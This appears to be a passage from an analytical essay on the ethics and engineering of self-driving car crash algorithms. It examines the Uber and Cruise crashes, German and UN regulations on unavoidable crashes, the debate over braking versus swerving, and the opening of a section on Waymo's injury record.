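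Even a perfect score would not have made the agent a utilitarian, because the "utilitarian" label depends only on the number of pedestrians in each direction. If staying on course would kill three passengers and swerving would kill one pedestrian, the label is to stay on course, even though the number of passengers is among the agent's 40 inputs. The pedestrian counts are also inputs, so a single line of code that picks the smallest of three numbers would match the labels, apart from any ties.

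## Two real crashes in which the software lacked a needed consideration: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two U.S. crashes led to unusually detailed accounts of the crash algorithms in cars on public roads. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street.

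A crash algorithm can fail to account for something important because nobody programmed it, because the software estimates it wrongly, or because the designers knowingly gave it up for something else. All three happened in both the 2018 Uber crash and the 2023 Cruise crash.

### Tempe: a person the software never recognised

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the first crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with driving software still under development. The software did all the driving on mapped routes, but an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, so the car was not yet fully autonomous.

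At 9:58 pm, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place without a crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. From then on, the software kept reclassifying her, and each change affected the path it predicted.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
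|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
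| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted movement from an object's typical goal and its earlier positions. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and assumed that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road. It therefore predicted that she would either stand still or move along the road beside the car.

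Uber had not programmed its software to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber almost certainly knew that people cross outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

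The wrong classifications were errors of estimation, which a harm-minimising cost function would not have corrected. The predicted paths made the probability of a collision practically zero until 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the car would have kept going until then however heavily the function weighted a pedestrian's death.

Assigning probabilities to several possible paths would have helped, because a classification that switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown is good reason to doubt any single predicted path. Suppose the software had assigned a 5% chance to the object moving into the car's lane, and that hitting it would be a thousand times as bad as losing a few seconds. The expected harm of carrying on would then be fifty times the harm of slowing down, even though the software had not identified the object.

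### What the car did once a crash was imminent

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking (0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration of gravity) or would require the braking force to build up faster than 5 m/s³. Engineers call the second quantity jerk. The software then followed these steps:

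1. For one second, it suppressed braking while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. This also gave the operator time to take over.
2. If the danger remained and the car could prevent the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed.
3. If the car could not prevent the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

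This was a crash algorithm, although nothing in it refers to ethics. Its last step makes sense only if the aim is to avoid collisions and all collisions count as equally bad. A utilitarian would care a great deal whether the car hits someone at 39 mph or at 20, because a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with speed.

In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

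A harm-minimising algorithm would have braked at once. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began, so stopping in time would have taken an average of about 0.85 g. Police found that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. It could therefore just have stopped if its brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes don't. With Uber's 0.71 g limit, the outcome depends heavily on the jerk limit. These are rough calculations from the NTSB's figures, ignoring any lag in the brakes:

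| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking, with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 mph |
| Immediate braking, with Uber's later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 mph |

If Uber had changed only the last step, allowing hard braking after the delay, the car would have slowed by less than 1 mph, because only 0.2 seconds remained and the old jerk limit still applied. The most shocking part of the design is that the software did not brake hard just to make an impact milder, but Uber also needed to change the delay and the jerk limit.

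### False alarms and late braking

Uber chose the delay because it feared false alarms. Software that mistakes a shadow or a plastic bag for a person may brake hard, and the driver behind may run into the car. Apart from the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking.

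The utilitarian criterion gives a simple rule for this trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *B* the harm that braking now would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that braking would cause if it is not. Braking has the lower expected harm when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If *B* is fifty times *C*, the car should brake whenever *p*, the chance that the hazard is real, is more than about 2%. If the software produces a hundred false emergencies for every real one, *p* is about 1%, and braking hard each time would do more harm than good. So a utilitarian could defend some delay before braking in a car with a poor detector.

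This defence has limits. The car travelled about 19 m during the second it spent checking, which was most of the distance it had left. It could have braked moderately while it checked. It could also have alerted the operator when the delay began, since a false alert would have done no harm, but Uber programmed the alert to sound only after the delay. Most importantly, a company that can't trust its detector at 45 mph can drive more slowly, which shortens the stopping distance and makes any collision less severe. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining this with a ban on braking when that could only reduce the severity of a crash, and with few other safeguards.

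The risk of false alarms also does little to justify that ban, because the ban took effect only after the software had spent a second checking whether the hazard was real.

The ordinary Volvo also had an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. The car switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, this standard safety feature, which used no ethical theory, would probably have come much closer to minimising harm than the software that replaced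 it.

### The operator and the company

Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her.

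Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those tests do not show that the car could do without the delay at 45 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Herzberg had crossed illegally in front of an approaching car, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

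But Uber had made an inattentive operator more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

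These failings affect the trade-off in the crash algorithm, because suppressing the brakes for a second is much less dangerous if a person is ready to brake. Uber's design depended on a high probability that the operator would step in, but no sensor measured that probability and the company hardly checked it. Research on automation gives good reason to doubt that it was high, because people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

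### San Francisco: a collision between two other people

Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on the second crash. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators. Both reports relied largely on information from Cruise, and the public version of Exponent's report blacks out much of the software's design.

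On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her without braking and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered that driver most at fault but also cited the pedestrian. The Cruise car had no passengers to protect.

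| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
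| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software had classified both correctly and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But when it planned the car's own path, it considered only whether either would get in the way. According to Exponent, it did not consider that they might collide with each other. Nobody had programmed it to do so, and the Munich planner and the planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues have the same gap. A harm-minimising car would have slowed down as soon as a crash in the next lane seemed likely, because people and vehicles can end up almost anywhere after a crash.

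Exponent concludes that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver probably would not have. The conclusion about human drivers is convincing, since they typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but the one about the software is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculations. By those calculations, the car would have missed her if it had requested full braking by 0.78 seconds before contact, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. If the car had started to brake when the Nissan hit her, it would have had about 23 m to stop and needed less than 7 m.

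### Why the car drove on

The worst decision came after the first impact. Cruise's software chose how to stop based on its estimate of how severe a collision was and where the car had been hit. After a serious collision, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. If the collision was less serious, the car pulled over to the edge of the road, out of the way of traffic.

The software located the impact using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The woman was lying low in front of the car, largely hidden from its lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, so it chose to pull over.

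Even then, the car had no need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again within a tenth of a second, too soon for Cruise's remote staff to intervene, and reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian.

The software did not recognize that a person was under the car. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them after the impact. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said that the cars would otherwise travel up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

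The misjudged impact location and the mislabelled map were both errors in things Cruise had programmed. Cruise made a deliberate trade-off in having the car move out of traffic after a less serious collision. This is often sensible, because a car that stops in a lane may cause another crash, and after a scrape with another vehicle it can usually move safely.

The balance is very different after the car has hit a person. Suppose that dragging someone is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put unless the chance that somebody is under or against it is below about 0.1%. That chance could not be ruled out so confidently here, because the collision system treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a possible person, and so already allowed for the car having hit one. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have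 noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. A rule to stay stopped until someone had looked would not have required better sensors or weighing one person against another.

### How Cruise responded

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. At a meeting that day, engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify this, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", or extremely rare event.

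This reasoning resembles a utilitarian calculation, but it compares too few options. Before solving the detection problem, Cruise could have considered changing the rule so that its cars stayed still after hitting anything that might be a person. Some lanes would have been blocked as a result. The calculation should include how little would be lost by removing the fault, as well as how rarely the fault appears.

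In its first meetings with the federal safety regulator and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise tried to show a full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. It also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, although senior staff knew it had not. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

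That finding deserves some caution, because the lawyers did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that they represented GM as well as Cruise, and that their report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Cruise then paused driverless operations in all its markets and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

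The company's silence also kept regulators from judging whether pulling over was a safe response, because they did not know what the maneuver had done. After a crash, the people responsible can correct a rule that leaves something out, but only if they learn what happened.

### What can be learned from two crashes

Neither crash shows whether automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and the San Francisco crash was the first time in over five million miles that a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. Comparing the two requires injury rates from a whole fleet, such as Waymo's.

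The crashes also can't show whether the deliberate trade-offs did more harm than good. Investigators examine a crash in which delayed braking contributed to a death, but not the rear-end collisions that cars avoided by ignoring false alarms, or the times when pulling over kept a stopped car from being hit. To judge these rules, a company would have to count how often they helped as well as how often they failed.

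The investigations show how particular omissions led to harm. The evidence is fairly strong because the cars recorded their own classifications, predictions and commands. The claims that new software would have prevented the harm are weaker because they come from the companies that wrote it.

The crashes also cast doubt on how much the weights discussed in earlier sections would matter in practice. Neither car had to choose between victims. Uber's car needed to brake and Cruise's needed to stay still, and those actions were right under nearly any moral theory. Better figures for how much a passenger counts against a pedestrian, or a child against an adult, would not have prevented either failure. Two cases cannot prove that real dilemmas are rare, but they show that a car can fail badly at minimising harm even when the right action is obvious.

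Finally, a self-driving car's crash can reveal a flaw shared by many other cars, whereas one person's mistake reveals little about how other people drive. An omission in a crash algorithm is present in every copy, including those in cars that have not yet been in a situation where it matters. All of Uber's Volvo test cars ran the same software as the one in Tempe, and Cruise had to recall 950 vehicles after a single crash.

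## German and United Nations rules for crashes that cannot be avoided

Uber and Cruise decided for themselves how hard their cars should brake and when a car should move off after a collision, but in Germany the legislature has taken over part of that decision. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, puts human life first and ignores personal characteristics. A United Nations regulation sets narrower conditions for when a car may swerve instead of braking. Engineers must still choose most of the numbers needed to apply a utilitarian criterion, and the rules sometimes forbid the action that would meet it.

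### The Ethics Commission's rules

The German law goes back to a panel that the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. According to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the fourteen members spent ten months on the subject and tried out self-driving cars themselves. In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued twenty rules. They call for cars that drive so defensively that dilemmas do not arise in the first place. For crashes that a car still cannot avoid, they lay down four principles:

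- The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, and people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission knew that the first principle was incomplete. Damage to property can include an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a whole city, either of which may hurt people. To minimise injuries consistently, a car would have to estimate such consequences. The commission recommended the simple rule anyway, because engineers can implement it and it should work in most cases.

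The commission also doubted that anyone could program an unquestionable answer to a choice between one life and another. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court reviewing the circumstances afterwards may find the driver not culpable. The commission saw no way to turn such judgements into instructions written in advance. Instead, it wanted an independent public agency to collect lessons from real crashes.

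### Counting victims in advance

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries, since a program that reduces injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare several. The commission based the ban on a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state must not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would use them as mere instruments.

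The commission distinguishes a crash algorithm from that case because, when programmers write it, nobody knows whom it will harm. A program that lowers everyone's risk is at that point in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later injures. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people no one can identify beforehand.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that every dilemma threatens either five people or one, and that everybody is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. A person in a dilemma then has a five-in-six chance of being hit if cars always hit the five, but only a one-in-six chance if they always hit the one. Before knowing their positions, all six should therefore prefer cars programmed to hit the one.

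Real people, however, are not equally likely to end up in every position. Someone who usually walks alone will more often be the one person than part of the group, and someone who never rides in cars gains nothing from a rule that protects passengers. The commission required the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Hardly any rule for choosing between victims would meet that condition if it were taken literally. A weaker condition, that nobody's risk may rise, is more practical, but engineers would need separate risk estimates for pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and others to check it. A utilitarian would require only that the total risk be lower.

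The commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, although the manufacturer would not be liable if it had done everything reasonable to prevent the death, as with a faulty airbag. The commission saw a possible exception when several people are already in immediate danger, since it then seemed reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest people. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

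These statements fit together most plausibly if the permitted choice depends on who is already in danger. A car with failed brakes that will hit one of two groups whatever it does may hit the smaller one, but a car heading for five people may not turn towards a sixth who was safe. On this reading, the commission would probably forbid Foot's tram driver to steer towards the one workman, even though most people, and every utilitarian, would want the driver to do so.

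The rules are harder to apply when passengers' lives are at risk. The commission describes a car on a hillside road that must either drive towards several children playing there or go over a cliff. It held that the law must not oblige people in a car to give up their lives for others, so the car may stay on the road. But if the children count as uninvolved, the people in the car must not sacrifice them. The twenty rules do not define who is uninvolved, and children playing on a road could count as either involved or uninvolved. The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White discussed this distinction in 2018.

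### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 the federal government put some of these principles into a bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It covers vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas. A person known as the technical supervisor can switch the driving system off from outside and approve unusual manoeuvres. Under section 1e, the vehicle must obey the traffic rules and carry a system for avoiding accidents, which has to meet three requirements:

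- (a) Its makers must build it both to prevent harm and to reduce any harm it cannot prevent.
- (b) When it has to harm one legal interest or another, it must weigh how important each one is, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
- (c) When it has to endanger one person's life or another's, it must not also weigh the people by their personal characteristics.

Parliament's transport committee changed only the grammar of this passage, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). Elsewhere in the bill, it corrected the definition of the safe state that a car must be able to reach on its own. The definition had mentioned only the safety of other road users and third parties, and the committee added the people inside the car.

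Requirement (a) is general, but it would rule out at least one real crash algorithm. Uber's software did not brake hard if that would only make an impact milder, so it was designed to avoid harm but not to reduce it. (The licensing authority can exempt test vehicles from section 1e, so a German version of Uber's test programme might not have had to comply.) Requirement (a) does not specify how to add harms up. The Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and the worst case can all count as ways of reducing harm. In the example of the cyclist and the barrier, these terms favoured different trajectories, and the Act gives no basis for choosing between them.

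It is unclear what "highest priority" in requirement (b) means when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that one manoeuvre carries a 1% chance of killing one person, while another gives each of three people a 50% chance of losing a leg. If life has strict priority, the car must choose the second, accepting 1.5 expected amputations to avoid 0.01 expected deaths, or 150 amputations for each life saved. Strict priority would also rule out driving, because every trip carries a greater risk of death than staying parked. An engineer therefore has to give life a large but finite weight, or set a probability below which a risk of death no longer takes precedence.

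The Act also appears to give preventing death priority over preventing other serious injuries, since the German constitution protects life and bodily integrity as separate interests. The Munich harm model treats death and other serious injuries alike, so it would need an addition to apply this priority.

Requirement (c) seems the easiest to program, because a car can leave age and sex out of its cost function. But age helps predict injury, since the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old. Using age for that purpose would still weigh a personal characteristic, at least indirectly, and the government's explanation of the bill lists physical constitution among the forbidden grounds. The law therefore bars information that a utilitarian would want in order to estimate harm accurately. The loss is small at present, because cars cannot reliably tell people's ages.

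Section 1e also doesn't settle whether a car may consider how many people would be harmed. Its three requirements omit the commission's ban on offsetting victims, its cautious approval of reducing injuries and its protection of the uninvolved. The government's explanation refers only in general terms to the commission's findings, human dignity and the right to life. A manufacturer could argue that saving five people instead of one counts as "reducing harm", and an opponent could answer that the constitution forbids it.

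The government explained this restraint in the Bundestag bill, arguing that rules for individual dilemmas could never cover every case, so the law should only set a framework for the programmers' parameters.

### From the Act to an approved car

The transport ministry added technical detail in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), most recently amended in May 2026. To avoid collisions, a car must take three steps, as well as the state of the art allows:

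1. It detects other road users, uninvolved people, animals and objects around it.
2. It predicts what they will do next and weighs the risks to all the legal interests affected, following section 1e.
3. It carries out a manoeuvre that fits the result, in particular braking or swerving.

This closely resembles the Munich planner's sequence of detection, prediction, risk and trajectory, except that the ordinance contains no weights.

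It is more specific about swerving, and requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers neither other people nor its own occupants. But every trajectory in real traffic carries some risk, so an engineer has to decide how much risk counts as endangering someone.

When a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, the ordinance also requires that the others' protection not rank below the occupants'. This forbids cars that put their passengers first, which many people in surveys would rather buy. The rule does not make clear what the car should do instead, and two readings are consistent with it. In the example of the truck heading for a car with five passengers, staying on course led to 2.5 expected deaths, and swerving towards the elderly man on the pavement led to 0.9. The car should swerve and probably kill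 the man if everyone simply counts equally, but it should brake and stay in its lane if the ordinance carries over the commission's ban on sacrificing the uninvolved.

| Question | Ethics Commission | Act and ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| People or property? | People first | Human life has the highest priority |
| May age or sex count? | No | No |
| May a car sacrifice one person to save several? | No, with a disputed exception for people already in danger | No explicit answer |
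| Should programming reduce injuries? | It may be justifiable | Yes, as "harm reduction" |
| Passengers or people outside? | Passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but must not sacrifice the uninvolved | People outside must not rank below passengers |

The rules would also have helped only partly in San Francisco. In Germany, a vehicle without ordinary controls may leave its safe state only when the technical supervisor releases it. This would keep such a car from setting off again with someone underneath. However, the Act defines the safe state as a stop "at the safest possible place", and Cruise's car moved again to find a better place to stop, so the rule would have helped only if the software had treated the first stop as final.

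After a crash, investigators may find it hard to check how a car weighed the risks. The Act lists thirteen kinds of data, including speed, acceleration and position, that the vehicle's keeper must store when there is an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. The list does not mention the objects the car detected, the paths it predicted or the risks it calculated. The investigators in Tempe could explain the crash only because Uber's car had recorded its classifications and predictions. Manufacturers may store more than the Act demands, and they must give the licensing authority access to their software and algorithms on request.

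### Rules that software can follow

In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans*, Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) call for regulators to be much more exact. Hölzer reports that they see a tension between German and European law and the way a car decides, which is by choosing among trajectories. A rule for human drivers can demand an "appropriate" reaction because a judge can decide later what was appropriate, but a car's planning software has to be given a number before the car sets off. They also argue that thorough testing of learning systems depends on "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior", which Hölzer says nobody has found yet.

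Paulo and Kirchmair make similar demands in their book. They want requirements that are clear enough to restrain companies' self-interest but leave engineers room to find the best technical solution. They also want regulators to take probabilities into account and to give guidance on balancing the various considerations.

The German ordinance shows that regulators can write rules precise enough to program. When predicting what others will do, a car must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². Engineers can calculate a following distance from this figure. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes that hard, it stops within about 9.6 m. An automated car that reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7.8 m/s² needs about 15 m, so it has to keep a gap of at least 5 or 6 m. A car that has to give way must also stay more than three seconds from a calculated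 collision with whoever has priority, unless the manufacturer can justify a different value. There are no comparable figures for the risk that a car may impose on a cyclist to protect its passengers.

The government's reason for staying abstract does not explain this difference. A list of individual dilemmas would have gaps, but a rule can be both general and exact. The maximum acceptable risk, which the Munich group left for society to decide, is a single number that applies in every situation. A number written into law would be partly arbitrary and would need revision whenever harm models improved, and politicians would have to defend it in public. But some such number ends up in the car anyway, and if the law does not set it, a company will, probably without disclosing it.

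### When a car may swerve

United Nations Regulation 157 comes closer to code. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car but rely on a person who must take over on request, so the cars are not fully autonomous. Hölzer argues that this hardly matters in an emergency, because a request to take over is useless moments before a collision. UN vehicle regulations of this kind are binding in the European Union. Under this one, a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if three conditions hold:

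1. The swerve is at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as braking would be.
2. It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
3. It does not force a vehicle in the lane that the car moves into to slow down unmanageably.

The first condition could apply to the total risk or to each person separately. Suppose that braking leaves a motorcyclist ahead with a 30% risk of serious injury and a passenger with 1%, while swerving reduces the motorcyclist's risk to zero and raises the passenger's to 3%. Swerving lowers the total from 31% to 3%, but it is less safe for the passenger. If the condition applies to each person separately, the car has to brake, even though this is much more likely to injure the motorcyclist. A utilitarian would read the condition as a comparison of totals.

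The second condition is a constraint that forbids the car from steering into one person to spare others, however many. This settles the question that the German ordinance leaves open, and the result conflicts with utilitarianism whenever the car's information is good. When the information is poor, the constraint may save lives. A car that often overestimates the danger ahead, for instance because it does not predict that an oncoming truck will steer back, would otherwise sacrifice people in the next lane needlessly.

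Engineers still have to set thresholds. Any swerve could cause a collision, so they must decide what probability of one is close enough to zero. They must also define "unmanageably" with a number, which differs between a small car and a loaded truck.

### The case for braking by default

Some authors would go further and make braking the standard response to every impending crash. Davnall's argument for this rests on the limited grip that braking and turning have to share:

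$$a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{turn}}^2 \le (\mu g)^2$$

Here *a*<sub>brake</sub> is how quickly the car loses speed, *a*<sub>turn</sub> is its sideways acceleration, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *μ* is the grip, around 0.8 to 1 on a dry road. A car that uses 80% of its grip for turning has only 60% left for braking. A car therefore slows fastest when it brakes in a straight line, and a lower speed makes any impact much less dangerous. If there are people at the same distance in both lanes, as in a typical trolley case, a car that swerves still hits someone, and at a higher speed than if it had braked in a straight line.

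Hölzer argues that a swerve is legitimate only if the car can reliably estimate the extra danger it creates. This is hard to estimate because other people, some of whom the car may not have detected, can react unpredictably. Leaving the road adds changes of surface, hidden obstacles and the risk of rolling over. Hölzer thinks that both the German Act and Regulation 157 allow a swerve only when its outcome is sufficiently foreseeable, and that braking is the right response until cars can manage these uncertainties.

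Hölzer also makes a moral argument for braking in lane. He expects most dilemmas on the road to begin with someone breaking the rules, and finds it questionable to endanger law-abiding people in the next lane as a result. He notes that even Thomson, whose bystander case made diverting the trolley famous, withdrew her approval of it in 2008. Braking in lane also resembles staying on course, the impartial rule that survey participants accepted most often.

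Hölzer works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and states that the views are his own. A carmaker has an interest in a simple rule that is easy to certify and to defend in court. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, although the physics does not depend on who presents it.

### Where the default runs into trouble

Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the physical argument can fail when the obstacles are at different distances. A rough calculation shows how different the distances must be. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a grip of 0.8, with one person 15 m ahead and another further away in the next lane. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the first person at about 46 km/h. If it first changes lanes, using all its grip to move 4 m sideways, it travels about 29 m forward before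 it can start to brake.

| Distance to the person in the next lane | Speed at impact after changing lanes |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 70 km/h |
| 44 m | 46 km/h |
| 50 m | 29 km/h |
| 55 m | The car stops in time |

The swerve is better only if the second person is almost three times as far away as the first. A real car cannot change direction as abruptly as this calculation assumes, so the second person would have to be even farther away. The objection is correct, but braking in a straight line is still better over a wide range of distances.

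The default has a more serious problem when there is an empty lane to swerve into. At 100 km/h, the same car needs about 49 m to stop but only about 20 m to move 2 m sideways, enough to miss a person or a narrow obstacle. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed, so above roughly 40 km/h a swerve can prevent collisions that braking cannot. A car that never swerved would cause avoidable deaths on fast roads. Braking is much easier to defend as a default with exceptions, and Regulation 157 shows what those exceptions could look like.

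Another objection is that braking in the lane by default is itself an ethical choice. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argued that a purely physical approach does not supply the ethical decision these cases need. When a car brakes in its lane, the people in that lane bear any remaining harm, even if there are five of them and only one person in the next lane. They may have done nothing wrong, and even someone who has broken a rule may be in the lane because of another driver, like the woman in San Francisco whom the Nissan threw in front of the Cruise car. Hölzer's argument from rule-breaking does not cover such cases well, but the argument from uncertainty does because it applies whoever is in the lane.

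That argument also gives a utilitarian a good reason to accept the default for now. If cars misjudge swerves often enough, a fleet that brakes will injure fewer people in total than one that swerves toward the smaller group. That could change as the cars get better at perception and prediction.

Even braking can involve a choice between people. Many of the driverless vehicles that German lawmakers had in mind are small shuttle buses, whose passengers may be standing. The ordinance normally limits acceleration and braking to 2.4 m/s² when passengers are standing or unbelted. At that limit, a bus travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 m to stop, compared with 4 or 5 m at full braking. If a child runs out 8 m ahead, the bus will hit the child if it brakes gently, but full braking may throw several passengers to the floor. The ordinance permits harder braking depending on the danger to the passengers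 and to people outside, but it gives no figure for how many falls are acceptable to avoid hitting the child.

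## Waymo's fleet: judging a car by its injury record

German law requires manufacturers to reduce harm but lets them choose most of the numbers in their crash algorithms. A utilitarian who cannot see those numbers can still judge a car by how many people it injures. This requires mileage data from a large fleet, and Waymo is the only American operator of driverless cars that publishes such data in any detail.

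### The record through June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with a benchmark, the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

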